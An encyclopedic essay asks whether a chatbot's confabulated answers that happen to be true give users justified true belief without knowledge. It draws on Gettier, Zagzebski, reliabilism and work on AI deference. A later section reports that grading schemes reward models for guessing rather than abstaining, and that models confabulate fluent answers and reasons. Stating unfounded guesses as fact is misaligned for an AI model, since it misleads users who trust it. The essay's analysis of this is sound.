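# Gettier cases produced by language model confabulation

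## Justified true belief, accidental truth and confabulation

A Gettier case is a justified true belief that is usually judged not to be knowledge, because its truth is accidental relative to the reasons for holding it. The American philosopher Edmund Gettier described two such cases in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963). Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce confabulations, which are answers that read like facts but are not based on information about those facts. Most confabulations are false, but occasionally one is true, and a user who had good grounds for trusting the model then holds a justified belief that is true only by coincidence.

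Whether that user knows the fact depends on what knowledge requires beyond justification, truth and belief, which philosophers still dispute. Some hold that the belief must not rest on a false premise. Others hold that the fact must help explain the belief, or that the belief could not easily have been false. Still others require that the source know the fact, or that the believer reach the truth through competence. The dispute goes back to Gettier's attack on the definition of knowledge as justified true belief.

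### Gettier's cases and the stopped clock

That definition is the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. A person S knows that P if and only if:

1. P is true,
2. S believes that P, and
3. S is justified in believing that P.

The first condition is needed because nobody can know a falsehood. For example, nobody knows that 84 is a prime number, because it isn't one. The second requires outright belief, which means the person has settled the question. Fairly high confidence is not enough. The third rules out lucky guesses. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), a man flips a coin and is sure, on no particular basis, that it will land tails. It does, but he did not know that it would. Justification in this sense requires adequate support for the belief, but the believer need not ever have argued for it. Most people have adequate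 support for believing that five plus five is ten, though few could defend that belief if asked.

Sources disagree about how many philosophers ever held this analysis. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, most epistemologists endorsed it before 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls that history "a convenient fiction", on the grounds that the analysis owes its canonical form mainly to its twentieth-century critics. Gettier was still responding to views that philosophers had put forward, as he cited close variants of the analysis from the 1950s by Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer.

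Gettier's argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The second is that if a person is justified in believing one proposition and correctly deduces another from it, they are justified in believing the other.

In his first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith is therefore justified in believing that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket. He deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, and by the second assumption he is justified in believing this too.

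In fact, Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, which he has not counted. His belief that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket is therefore both justified and true. But Smith does not know this, because his own coins make the belief true, and he formed it by counting the coins of a man who will not get the job.

Gettier's second case has the same structure. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones does not own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

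Both cases depend on a slightly artificial piece of logic, and new readers sometimes suspect a trick. Bertrand Russell's stopped clock example, which Cambridge University Press' *Knowing what knowing is* (2018) takes from his 1948 book *Human Knowledge*, does not use this logic. Someone checks the time on a clock that has stopped, but happens to look when its hands are right, and so forms a true belief that nobody would call knowledge.

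Russell's target was different from Gettier's. Griffin (2015) points out in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire* that Russell used the clock only against the view that true belief is enough for knowledge, so he did not try to show that the belief was also justified. The justification is easy to add. Griffin, following the philosopher Israel Scheffler, supposes that the clock has just come back from a repairer who swore it was in perfect order. The belief is then justified, but true only by accident. The pattern is also far older than Russell or Gettier. Around 770 the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a thirsty traveller who sees a mirage, walks to the spot and finds water there, under a rock.

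The clock is the most like a chatbot of these cases. People consult it because clocks usually work, and its face looks the same whether or not it is running.

### Zagzebski's recipe

After 1963 many philosophers tried to repair the analysis by adding a fourth condition. Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, argued that a whole class of such repairs must fail, and gave a procedure for producing the counterexample to each of them:

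1. Take a belief that is justified strongly enough for knowledge, and that meets whatever further condition the theory imposes, but which bad luck has made false.
2. Add a second piece of luck, independent of the justification, that makes the belief true after all.

Her main illustration is a woman named Mary, whose eyesight is good but not perfect. From fifteen feet away, in somewhat dim light, Mary sees a man in her husband's usual chair and believes that her husband is sitting in the living room. She has identified him this way many times and been right. Today the man is her husband's brother, who looks much like him and whom she has strong reason to think is in Australia. Her belief is false, though she has not been unusually careless. In a second version of the case, her husband is also sitting in the room, on the other side, where Mary cannot see him. Her belief is now true, but her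 eyesight, attention and reasons are the same as before, and she still does not know where her husband is.

Many theories define knowledge as true belief plus a further ingredient, X. If X does not guarantee truth, then someone could hold a false belief that has X. That person lacks knowledge. We can then change some fact that has no bearing on X, so that the belief comes out true. The belief still has X, but the believer is no better connected to the fact than before, so true belief plus X is not enough for knowledge. The argument does not depend on what X is. X can be good evidence, a reliable faculty or a properly functioning mind, and Zagzebski builds cases against theories of each kind. She concludes that Gettier cases are inescapable for any account on which X is closely tied to truth but does not guarantee it.

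A medical example shows that a justified belief can be true by accident even when all the evidence for it is true. A patient has every symptom of a certain virus and very high levels of antibodies against it, and no other known virus fits, so the doctor diagnoses that virus. By bad luck, an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies are left over from an old infection because the patient's body keeps them unusually long. By good luck, the diagnosis is still right, because the patient has just caught the diagnosed virus, too recently for symptoms or antibodies to show. The doctor's reasoning includes no false belief, but the evidence has nothing to do with the infection that makes the diagnosis right.

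Zagzebski considers how a theorist might avoid Gettier cases. One way is to define justification so that no false belief can be justified, which blocks the first step of the recipe. Few philosophers have done this, although the view has current defenders. Ordinary evidence about the world almost never entails the beliefs people base on it, so this standard could rule out most empirical knowledge. A theorist could instead loosen the connection between justification and truth so far that luck no longer rules out knowledge, and accept that Gettier's Smith knows. Or the theorist could add the exclusion of luck to the definition of knowledge, but would then have to explain what luck is.

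Two limits of the recipe matter for borderline cases. First, it works only on conditions that a false belief could meet. It does not work against a theory that requires the fact itself to cause the belief, because a fact that does not obtain causes nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counts such theories as failures too, but for other reasons. Second, it is an open question whether the double stroke of luck belongs to every Gettier case or only to those the recipe yields. Turri, in *Manifest Failure*, holds that it is essential to all of them, and quotes a more cautious remark by Zagzebski that some counterexamples in the literature lack it.

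### Harmless luck and luck in being right

Much ordinary knowledge depends on luck. Someone wins an encyclopedia in a raffle, reads it, and loses a number of old misconceptions. The winner was lucky to get this evidence and would not have the new beliefs without the raffle, but still knows what the articles taught. Similarly, a person who opens a chatbot by accident and receives an answer drawn from a good source is lucky to get the evidence and still gains knowledge from it.

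Veritic luck, the kind that prevents knowledge, is luck in a belief's being true, given how the believer formed it. *Anti-luck epistemology and the Gettier problem* (Pritchard, 2015) distinguishes it from luck in obtaining evidence by holding fixed the basis for the belief and ignoring how the believer came by it. The raffle winner's belief was never likely to be false, because it was based on the encyclopedia article, but the person relying on the stopped clock would have formed a false belief at almost any other minute of the day.

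Pritchard distinguishes two forms of veritic luck. In one, intervening luck, something breaks the link between belief and fact, but the belief is true by coincidence. His example is a farmer who sees a sheep-shaped object in a field, in good light and at close range, and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. The object is a hairy dog, but a real sheep stands hidden behind it. The farmer's belief is true, but the sheep played no part in causing it. Gettier's own cases and the stopped clock also involve intervening luck.

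In environmental luck, the link between the fact and the belief is intact, but the surroundings could easily have led to a false belief. Suppose a station hall has twenty clocks, nineteen of which have stopped at various hours. A traveller glances at the one that is running and reads the correct time from it. A glance at any other clock would very probably have produced an error that the traveller could not have detected. The stock example in the literature is a driver who looks at the one real barn in a district full of convincing façades.

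People are less sure whether the traveller has knowledge than whether the farmer does. Pritchard grants that the intuition against knowledge is weaker in environmental cases, and he attributes this to the larger part the believer's own abilities play in reaching the truth. He still denies that the believer knows, because the believer could so easily have been wrong. Not everyone agrees, so environmental cases don't support a confident verdict, but they are useful for distinguishing between theories of knowledge.

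### How a model produces recalled and confabulated answers

A chatbot's language model produces an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. No step in this loop checks the emerging sentence against a list of facts. The probabilities depend on many numerical settings, which developers adjusted during training until the model predicted a huge body of text well, and then adjusted further so that its outputs would read as useful replies.

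Suppose a user asks for Charles Darwin's date of birth. The training text gives the date many times, so after the words "Charles Darwin was born on", the model assigns nearly all the probability to the tokens for 12 February 1809. This is a recalled answer, a correct output that the model produces because reliable information about the fact was in its training data or in a document the system retrieved.

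Now suppose the user asks for the birthday of a village schoolteacher, which the training data do not contain. In thousands of biographies in those data, a day and a month follow the words "was born on", so the model gives high probability to producing a date but has no basis for favouring the right one. It samples, say, 3 June. The resulting sentence is as fluent as the one about Darwin because the same biographies supplied the form of both, although the data supplied the content only for Darwin.

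The model's probabilities may still be concentrated on one date for Darwin and spread over many for the teacher, but the user sees only the tokens that the software picked. Even the probabilities are an imperfect guide, because a model can assign most of the probability to an answer that is merely typical.

Developers can reduce the problem by training a model to decline when it lacks information, or by letting it search the web and write its answer from the pages it finds. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, accepts that retrieval and filtering improve accuracy but argues that errors persist because the model is still predicting likely words. The frequency of errors varies greatly by subject. Shao cites a test in which only 0.6% of the references ChatGPT gave on scientific topics with an established consensus were fabricated, and rightly treats the figure as episodic evidence,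 not a general rate. She also suggests that fluency, coherence and an authoritative tone make fabricated answers believable, though this still needs empirical testing. A weaker claim is enough here, namely that the wording of the answer about the schoolteacher need not show that it differs from the answer about Darwin.

A confabulation is plausible text that a language model produces without support for that particular claim from its training data or from sources. This definition concerns only how the output arose, so a confabulation can be true or false.

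Many writers define their terms differently. Shao uses the more common word "hallucination" for inaccurate outputs that appear plausible. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in technical work on detecting confabulations, also include falsity in the definition of "confabulation". This is sensible for their purposes, because wrong answers do most of the harm and a tester with an answer key can count them.

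A definition of confabulation that includes falsity excludes the cases that matter here for the theory of knowledge, in which a confabulated answer happens to be true. Suppose that a model with no relevant information gives a birthday for each of 365 people. If birthdays are spread evenly over the year, it should get about one right by chance. The definition would class about 364 of these answers as confabulations but not the correct one, although the model produced all of them in the same way. An accuracy score does much the same, because it groups the lucky date with correct answers about well-known birthdays such as Darwin's.

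The two definitions also differ on false claims that a model repeats from a source. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, which places generated summaries above search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Shao uses this as an opening example of a hallucination, and it is one if hallucinations are defined by inaccuracy. Under the definition based on origin, it is not a confabulation, because the claim had a source, but it is not a recalled answer either, because the information was unreliable. Errors that a model repeats from its sources therefore belong to neither class.

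If confabulation is defined by its origin, it is often hard to identify, because a confabulation that happens to be true can be worded identically to a recalled answer. The boundary is also a matter of degree. A model that invents a title for a paper by a well-known economist may have no record of such a paper but may have learned a good deal about the economist's subjects, which makes its invention better than a random guess. The words "for that particular claim" in the definition draw the line at information about the paper itself, and some outputs will be borderline.

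The schoolteacher case resembles Zagzebski's recipe. A user consults a model that usually recalls its answers. The model has the bad luck of having nothing to recall about the schoolteacher's birthday, so it confabulates a date, 3 June, which by good luck is correct. The birth played no part in producing the user's belief, so this is intervening luck, as with the farmer and the hidden sheep. Suppose the user had instead asked for a reading list, received one recalled reference among a dozen invented ones, and happened to rely on the genuine one. The belief would then be connected to the fact, and the luck would be environmental, as with the traveller under the working clock. In both cases the recipe requires a justified belief, and a model's confident tone does not by itself justify believing a stranger's date of birth.

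## When a lucky model answer is a Gettier case and when it is only a lucky guess

Only someone with a justified belief can be in a Gettier case, so the same lucky answer can put one reader in a Gettier case and not another, depending on each reader's grounds for believing it. Without good grounds, a reader's true belief "may as well be a lucky guess" (*Gettier Problems*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A quiz contestant who copies a chatbot's date onto the answer sheet without deciding whether it is right really is guessing, because she has no belief to justify.

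Some writers credit language models with beliefs of their own, so it matters whether the belief in question is the user's or the model's. The user's belief can be justified even if the model has no beliefs, just as a person can have a justified belief about the temperature from reading a thermometer.

### Three users and one date

Suppose three people ask a chatbot for the village schoolteacher's birthday, and all three believe its confabulated but correct answer, 3 June.

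Helen writes local history. Over two years she has compared sixty of the chatbot's dates with published sources, and fifty-eight matched. Owen believes whatever appears on the screen and has never checked any of it. Ruth has heard from an archivist that this chatbot invents dates for little-known people. She has no reason to dismiss the warning, but she believes the date anyway.

Internalists hold that justification depends on what is available from the believer's perspective, such as evidence, memories and reasoning. On this account Helen is justified, because fifty-eight matches out of sixty are good evidence that the next date is correct. Owen has no evidence that the chatbot is reliable and Ruth has evidence that it isn't, so neither is justified and only Helen is in a Gettier case.

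Helen does not need to be able to recite her evidence, and Le Morvan (2002, *Is mere true belief knowledge?*) would agree. Her trust in the chatbot could stay justified even if she forgot the individual checks. Owen, however, never had any grounds for trusting it.

Reliabilists judge the same three people differently. In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) describe reliabilism as the view that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that produced it. Suppose this chatbot gets 95% of dates right, and the process is simply believing any date it gives. Helen and Owen both used that process, so both are justified and in a Gettier case.

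Ruth used it too, so a simple reliabilism would also count her belief as justified. Alvin Goldman, whose 1979 paper made reliabilism a standard position, avoided this result by adding that a belief is unjustified if the believer had another reliable process available that would have led her to give it up. Ruth had such a process available because she could have heeded the archivist.

The result also depends on how we describe the process. We could describe what all three did just as accurately as "believing this chatbot about people missing from its training data," a process that yields the right birthday about once in 365 attempts. Under this description, none of them, not even Helen, is justified.

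| User | Internalist | Reliabilist: "trusting this chatbot on dates" | Reliabilist: "trusting it on people missing from its training data" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen, good record | Gettier case | Gettier case | Unjustified |
| Owen, blind trust | Unjustified | Gettier case | Unjustified |
| Ruth, warned | Unjustified | Unjustified, given Goldman's condition | Unjustified |

Epistemologists call this the generality problem and have not agreed on a solution. A reliabilist who always chose the narrow description would conclude that confabulations never produce Gettier cases, because trusting a confabulation is never reliable. But the same choice would make Russell's clock-reader unjustified, since reading a stopped clock is not reliable either. Anyone who accepts the stopped clock as a Gettier case should accept Helen's too.

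Owen's position also depends on a dispute about testimony. DuVall (2026) illustrates it in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* with two cases. In the first, a friend with a long record of honesty tells you that the main road is closed. In the second, a new neighbour tells you, and you have no evidence for or against the neighbour's reliability. Reductionists hold that you need positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, so you are justified in believing only the friend. Elizabeth Fricker, a leading reductionist, holds that presuming a speaker trustworthy amounts to gullibility.

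Anti-reductionists allow you to believe the neighbour as long as nothing counts against it, and an anti-reductionist might let Owen believe the model on the same terms. DuVall disagrees, arguing that a belief formed merely on a model's word is unjustified under reductionism, anti-reductionism and a mixture of the two. Helen's belief could still be justified, because she has a record to go on as well as the model's word.

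### Whether a good record justifies trust

People usually defend relying on a source's record by arguing that if the source is right more often than you are, you will do better by adopting its answers than by mixing in your own judgement. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems have earned deference, but treats their outputs as reasons to weigh alongside others. Lange argues that a user should hold back from deferring if the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system, if the system shows signs of bias or recurring error, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if the user has evidence that the system probably did not consider.

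Ruth's warning is a sign of recurring error. Helen's case depends on the domain she tested. She could check only dates that appear in published sources, which also make up most of the training data. Her sixty checks are therefore weak evidence of the model's accuracy about people who never appeared in print. The schoolteacher is outside the domain she tested, although the question looks to her like the sixty she checked.

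*On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) explains why this is a particular problem with language models. Magnus uses the term calibration for Helen's method of testing a source on what she already knows and then trusting it on the rest. This works with an ordinary source because it would be a coincidence if the source stopped being reliable exactly where the reader's knowledge ended. But a chatbot's reliability on one topic is a poor guide to its reliability on the next.

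Magnus's example is the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a label that occurs in only a handful of philosophy papers. When he asked ChatGPT about the thesis directly, it replied that it had no information. When he first asked about the related and much-discussed subject of inductive risk, the answer could be pretty good. But when he then asked how the thesis related to inductive risk, ChatGPT wrote several paragraphs that were often terrible. Once, it attributed the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, although the thesis's name alone shows that this is wrong. A reader who had tested ChatGPT with the question about inductive risk would have gained confidence in it just before the errors began. Magnus used the ChatGPT of 2023, and newer models may handle this question better, but calibration remains risky wherever accuracy varies sharply between neighbouring topics.

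He finds similar trouble with four other ways of judging a source:

- **Authority:** a chatbot has no concern for the truth of what it produces, so in his view it cannot be an authority.
- **Style:** people who write like physicists usually know some physics, but a model learns the style whether or not it gets the physics right.
- **Content:** an absurd answer gives the reader reason to reject it, but a plausible one gives little reason to accept it, and 3 June is as plausible as any other day.
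- **Sampling:** asking several chatbots adds little, and a reader who consults traditional sources as well hardly needs the chatbot.

Chatbots that link to web pages make sampling easier, though a reader who opens the page is then relying on the page.

Helen's justification depends on what she has learned about the chatbot. An internalist can count her as justified while she has no reason to suspect that its accuracy falls sharply for obscure people, but once she reads Magnus, her position is closer to Ruth's. A general notice that the chatbot "can make mistakes" would not have the same effect, because encyclopedias make mistakes too. Magnus does not claim to have proved the stronger conclusion that nobody can reasonably trust a chatbot, under which lucky confabulations would produce only unjustified true beliefs and no Gettier cases.

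Rathkopf and Heinrichs question whether even an excellent score is enough to show that a system's verdicts are well justified. Suppose that an oncologist judges 950 of 1,000 cases correctly and a medical AI judges 990 correctly, and that they disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. If only error rates matter, the AI's verdict is better justified. Rathkopf and Heinrichs challenge this view with an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which Roger labels pictures of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. These mistakes hardly affect his score, but they undermine our confidence that his beliefs about cubes were well justified.

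They call such mistakes strange errors. An error is strange if it results from a change in the input that people would not notice or would consider irrelevant, and if people who knew the right answer would find it wildly wrong. Their main examples come from image classifiers. A wrong birthday meets only the first condition. When the schoolteacher's name replaces Darwin's, the model confabulates an answer instead of recalling one, and the user may see no important difference between the questions. But answering 9 October instead of 3 June is an ordinary mistake that a person could easily make.

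Their point still applies to Helen, because an error rate does not show where the errors fall. Her two failures in sixty would matter little if they were scattered at random, but if both concerned people who barely appear in print, they would be a good reason to doubt the schoolteacher's date. The argument is less convincing as a reason to discount reliability in general. Rathkopf and Heinrichs concede that rejecting models for strangeness could mean choosing less accurate ones, and most patients would want the more accurate diagnosis.

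### Whether a model could be in a Gettier case itself

A model could be in a Gettier case only if it had beliefs and justification. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) worked out what five philosophical definitions of knowledge would each require of a language model. They count a model as believing a proposition when its confidence in that proposition is high compared with the alternatives.

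They then surveyed 105 people, of whom about half were philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Respondents rated plain-language versions of the definitions from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). In the table, ratings of 1 or 2 count as disagreement and 4 or 5 as agreement.

| A model knows a proposition if... | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| it is true, and the model believes it, believes all that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
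| it is true, the model believes it, and the model can give a rationale | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| it is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| it is true, the model believes it, and only truthfulness motivates the cause of the belief | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| the model probably has a true belief in it and in the relevant propositions that follow | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

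Among the philosophers, 54% said that language models do not have knowledge now and 11% said that they do. The computer scientists were split, with 31% answering no and 34% yes. More people in both groups (24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists) accepted that models could know things in theory.

These figures are at best a rough guide. The researchers recruited volunteers through mailing lists and their own contacts. The sample was also small, and 11% of the philosophers is about six people. The researchers illustrated the definitions with a story in which a scientist proves that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. Nothing in that story is true by luck, so the answers don't show how the respondents would judge a lucky confabulation.

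A model can know a fact under one of these definitions but not under another. Fierro and colleagues asked a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whether platypuses are mammals, and it correctly answered yes. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. These last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model fails the first definition. It meets the second because it gave a sound explanation when asked, and the last because that definition tolerates some inconsistency. The first definition is very strict, since no human believes everything that follows from their beliefs.

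The definition of belief already excludes many lucky dates from being Gettier cases. If the model spreads its confidence over the whole year, it does not believe that the teacher was born on 3 June, even if the software happens to pick that date, so the output is strictly a guess. But if training has left the model strongly inclined towards one date, it does count as believing that the teacher was born on that date.

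Whether this belief is justified depends on what counts as a rationale. The definition accepts a rationale produced by ad hoc methods, so a model that added "according to the parish register" might qualify, even if it had invented the register. Fierro and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which a tester must either trace the belief to training text that clearly states the fact or verify the reasoning behind it. A confabulation has no such support, so by this test the model has an unjustified true belief and is not in a Gettier case.

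A better candidate for a Gettier case would be an answer from a model whose training data include a reliable biography of another teacher with the same name, who also happened to be born on 3 June. The answer would then have a good source, but one about the wrong person.

Respondents liked the fourth definition best, but it is also the hardest to test. Fierro and colleagues suggest that researchers might one day apply it by examining a model's internal workings to distinguish the mechanisms of recall from those of guessing. None of this decides Helen's case unless a source must itself know what it passes on.

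### The claim that all of a model's justifications are fake

Hunter Kallay and Kristina Gehrman, philosophers at the University of Tennessee, make a much broader claim in an essay for VentureBeat. They argue that language models produce Gettier cases whenever they produce true statements, and not just when they confabulate. Their argument has four steps:

1. To be justified in believing a report, a person needs to know that the report is reliable.
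2. A language model extends patterns in text, and this process has nothing to do with whether the output is justified or true.
3. Evidence for a true output probably exists somewhere in the training data, but it "played no role" in producing the output.
4. If asked to explain itself, the model therefore produces only a "Gettier justification", a piece of text that imitates a justification.

They compare the user with Dharmottara's traveller. The hidden water did nothing to cause the mirage, and they argue that the evidence in the training data likewise did nothing to cause the output.

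The third step is false for recalled answers. If the training text had consistently given a different date for Darwin's birth, the model would very probably have given that date instead. So the evidence in that text helped cause the answer, much as real water causes a traveller to see water.

The comparison is also inexact for confabulations. Kallay and Gehrman suppose that the evidence is in the data but unused, whereas the data contain no evidence for the schoolteacher. Their description best fits a case between the two, in which the birthday appears once in the training data, but the model fails to learn it and then makes up a date that happens to be right.

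Kallay and Gehrman could reply that the texts about Darwin caused the output but did not justify it, because the model did not weigh them as evidence. But this standard would also rule out a printed almanac, which weighs no evidence, and people do learn dates from almanacs. The test for the reader is whether the process that produced the text was sensitive to the facts, and for Darwin's birthday it was.

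Their two main claims are also in tension. They write that a fake justification is no justification. If the user had no other grounds, the belief would be unjustified and could not be a Gettier case. Their comparison with the mirage holds only if the user has good but misleading grounds, as Helen does. The model's stated reasons may well fail to reflect how it reached its answer, but that is a separate fault from the user lacking grounds, because a user can have good grounds for trusting an answer without asking for the model's reasons.

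### Views on which the user knows after all

The argument so far has assumed that a person in a Gettier case lacks knowledge, which some philosophers deny. Crispin Sartwell holds that knowledge is simply true belief. Aikin (2010) sets out and criticises his arguments in *‘Knowledge is True Belief’ Rebutted*. In one of Sartwell's examples, a parent keeps believing that a son is innocent of murder as the evidence against him mounts. The son is innocent, and Sartwell counts the parent as knowing it. On this view, Helen, Owen and Ruth all know the schoolteacher's birthday, but the quiz contestant does not, because Sartwell denies that a guess is a belief.

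Aikin replies with a gambler named Carl, who loves the number three and bets his house on it at Keno. Three comes up, and the dealer lets Carl claim that he knew it would, because only the result affects the payout and an argument would be awkward. Carl's wife would not let the claim pass. Aikin concludes that people often let a claim to knowledge pass when they care only whether the belief is true, but this does not make the claim correct. Similarly, a friend writing a birthday card may not care how Owen came by the date, but an archivist compiling a register would ask.

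Sartwell also presents a dilemma. If justification is valuable only as a means to true belief, then it is a test for knowledge and not part of it. If it is valuable for its own sake, then knowledge has two goals that can conflict, and the concept is incoherent. Aikin rejects the second half. A good sport must play well and keep to the rules, and these aims can conflict, but the idea of a good sport is still coherent. He leaves the first half for reliabilists to answer, since they tie justification to getting the truth. Le Morvan answers it by distinguishing criteria essential to knowledge from those accidental to it, which allows a means to truth to also be part of knowledge.

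Aikin's other objection is about modesty. A person who is aware of believing something takes that belief to be true. If she also accepts Sartwell's view that true belief is knowledge, she must regard every such belief as knowledge, however casually she formed it. This is a good reason to be uncomfortable with the view, though a theory can have bad effects on those who believe it and still be true.

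Turri's *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* examines Stephen Hetherington's 1999 suggestion that people in Gettier cases do know, but only just. They have a justified true belief, but could very easily have had a justified false one. According to Hetherington, philosophers notice how fragile this knowledge is and mistake it for ignorance. On this view, Helen barely knows the birthday, but she knows Darwin's comfortably.

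Turri objects that people don't make this mistake in other cases. Catherine, distracted by tragic news, sees a cat in her yard but could easily have formed no belief about it. Courtney faces a firing squad, all ten rifles misfire, and she believes that she is still alive. Both women came very close to not knowing, yet people readily say that they know. If coming close to not knowing were enough to explain why people deny knowledge in Gettier cases, we should be tempted to deny it here too. Hetherington's critics can say that some kinds of near miss are compatible with knowledge but the kind in Gettier cases is not, although they then have to explain the difference.

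*The Gettier-illusion* (Hetherington, 2012) also argues that those who accept the usual verdict are unwittingly demanding infallible grounds. Helen's two beliefs suggest otherwise. Her grounds for trusting the chatbot about Darwin are just as fallible as her grounds for trusting it about the schoolteacher. Someone can still grant that she knows Darwin's date and deny that she knows the schoolteacher's, so their objection can't be only that her grounds are fallible.

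According to a review of his 2016 book *Knowledge and the Gettier Problem* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Hetherington now accepts that beliefs in Gettier cases are not knowledge, but denies that this refutes the traditional analysis. He holds that the evidence in such cases is not good enough, because the believer is unaware of some crucial circumstance. Helen, for example, would be unaware that the model had no information about the schoolteacher. The reviewer objects that Hetherington does not specify which circumstances a believer must be aware of, and that requiring awareness of all of them would leave people with almost no knowledge.

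## The guess that matches the truth

The schoolteacher's birthday is the simplest kind of lucky confabulation, because the model has no information about the date and the answer is either right or wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

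A blind guess is one of the possible answers, picked without any information favouring the right one. A blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, ignoring leap years. If one of DeepSeek's three dates had been correct, it would have come from the same process as the other two, and a reader with good reason to trust the model would have been in Helen's position.

### Why training and grading favour guessing

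Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, would lead to errors even if the text contained none. For an unknown birthday, the best prediction spreads the probability over all 365 dates. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never give a wrong date, but it would predict text very badly.

To make this precise, they compare producing statements with judging them. Suppose we mix true statements with an equal number of random errors and ask which are valid. Any language model can serve as the judge, if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of plausible errors. They prove that

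error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model's output is an error, the misjudgement rate is the share of the mixture it classifies wrongly, and V is the set of valid statements. The term δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it counts as valid and their true frequency, and ordinary training keeps it small. |V|/|E| is also small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones misjudges about half the mixture, so nearly all the birthdays it produces will be wrong.

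For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the error rate depends on the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of observations seen only once to estimate how much remained unseen.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that some algorithm can keep its error rate to about s − s/365 plus a term that shrinks as the training data grow, where s is the share of facts seen once. The s/365 is subtracted because a model that guesses dates for a share s of the questions will be right by luck on one in 365 of those guesses.

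These results hold whether "hallucination" means a plausible falsehood or an output without grounding in the training data. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala has no separate notion of truth and counts as a fact anything the relevant distribution of documents could contain. Under this framework, if those documents never give the schoolteacher's birthday, "3 June" is a hallucination even though it is correct.

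Later training should teach the model to decline such questions. According to Kalai and colleagues, the usual tests discourage this because they give one point for a correct answer and none for either an error or "I don't know". Under this scoring, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, gives the example of a model that guesses "September 10" for an unknown birthday. The guess has a small chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

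One proposal is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores zero, then a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L. This is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L), so with a one-point penalty, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p is above 50%.

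The penalty needed to deter a blind guess depends on the number of options. For a birthday, any penalty above 1/364 of a point is enough. The penalty must exceed a third of a point with four options and a full point with two. A mild penalty would therefore discourage guessing at dates but not at yes-or-no questions, which could still be answered correctly by luck.

Results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, illustrate the incentive. OpenAI reports these figures for two of its models:

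| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it made almost three times as many errors. It answered an additional 51% of the questions but gained only two percentage points in accuracy. If both models had the same information, about 4% of those extra answers were right, though this is a rough estimate because the models differ. The argument about scoring is sound, but neither it nor this comparison shows how much of today's guessing the tests have caused. The high abstention rate of gpt-5-thinking-mini shows that developers can train models to decline despite the incentive to guess.

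### Drawing the answer again

A single answer doesn't show whether the model guessed, but asking again often does. If Helen asked again for the schoolteacher's birthday, a model guessing blindly would give a different date 364 times in 365, whereas it would almost always give the same date for Darwin's.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a general test. It has three steps:

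1. Draw several answers to the same question. They used ten in their main experiments.
2. Group answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the probability.

If all ten answers agree, the entropy is zero. If they give ten different dates, each p estimated from the counts is 1/10, so the entropy is log 10, or about 2.3 using natural logarithms. Answers are grouped by meaning because a model can phrase one recalled fact in many ways, and the differences in wording would otherwise look like uncertainty.

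Across thirty combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy scored 0.790 at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. An entropy measure that ignored meaning scored 0.691.

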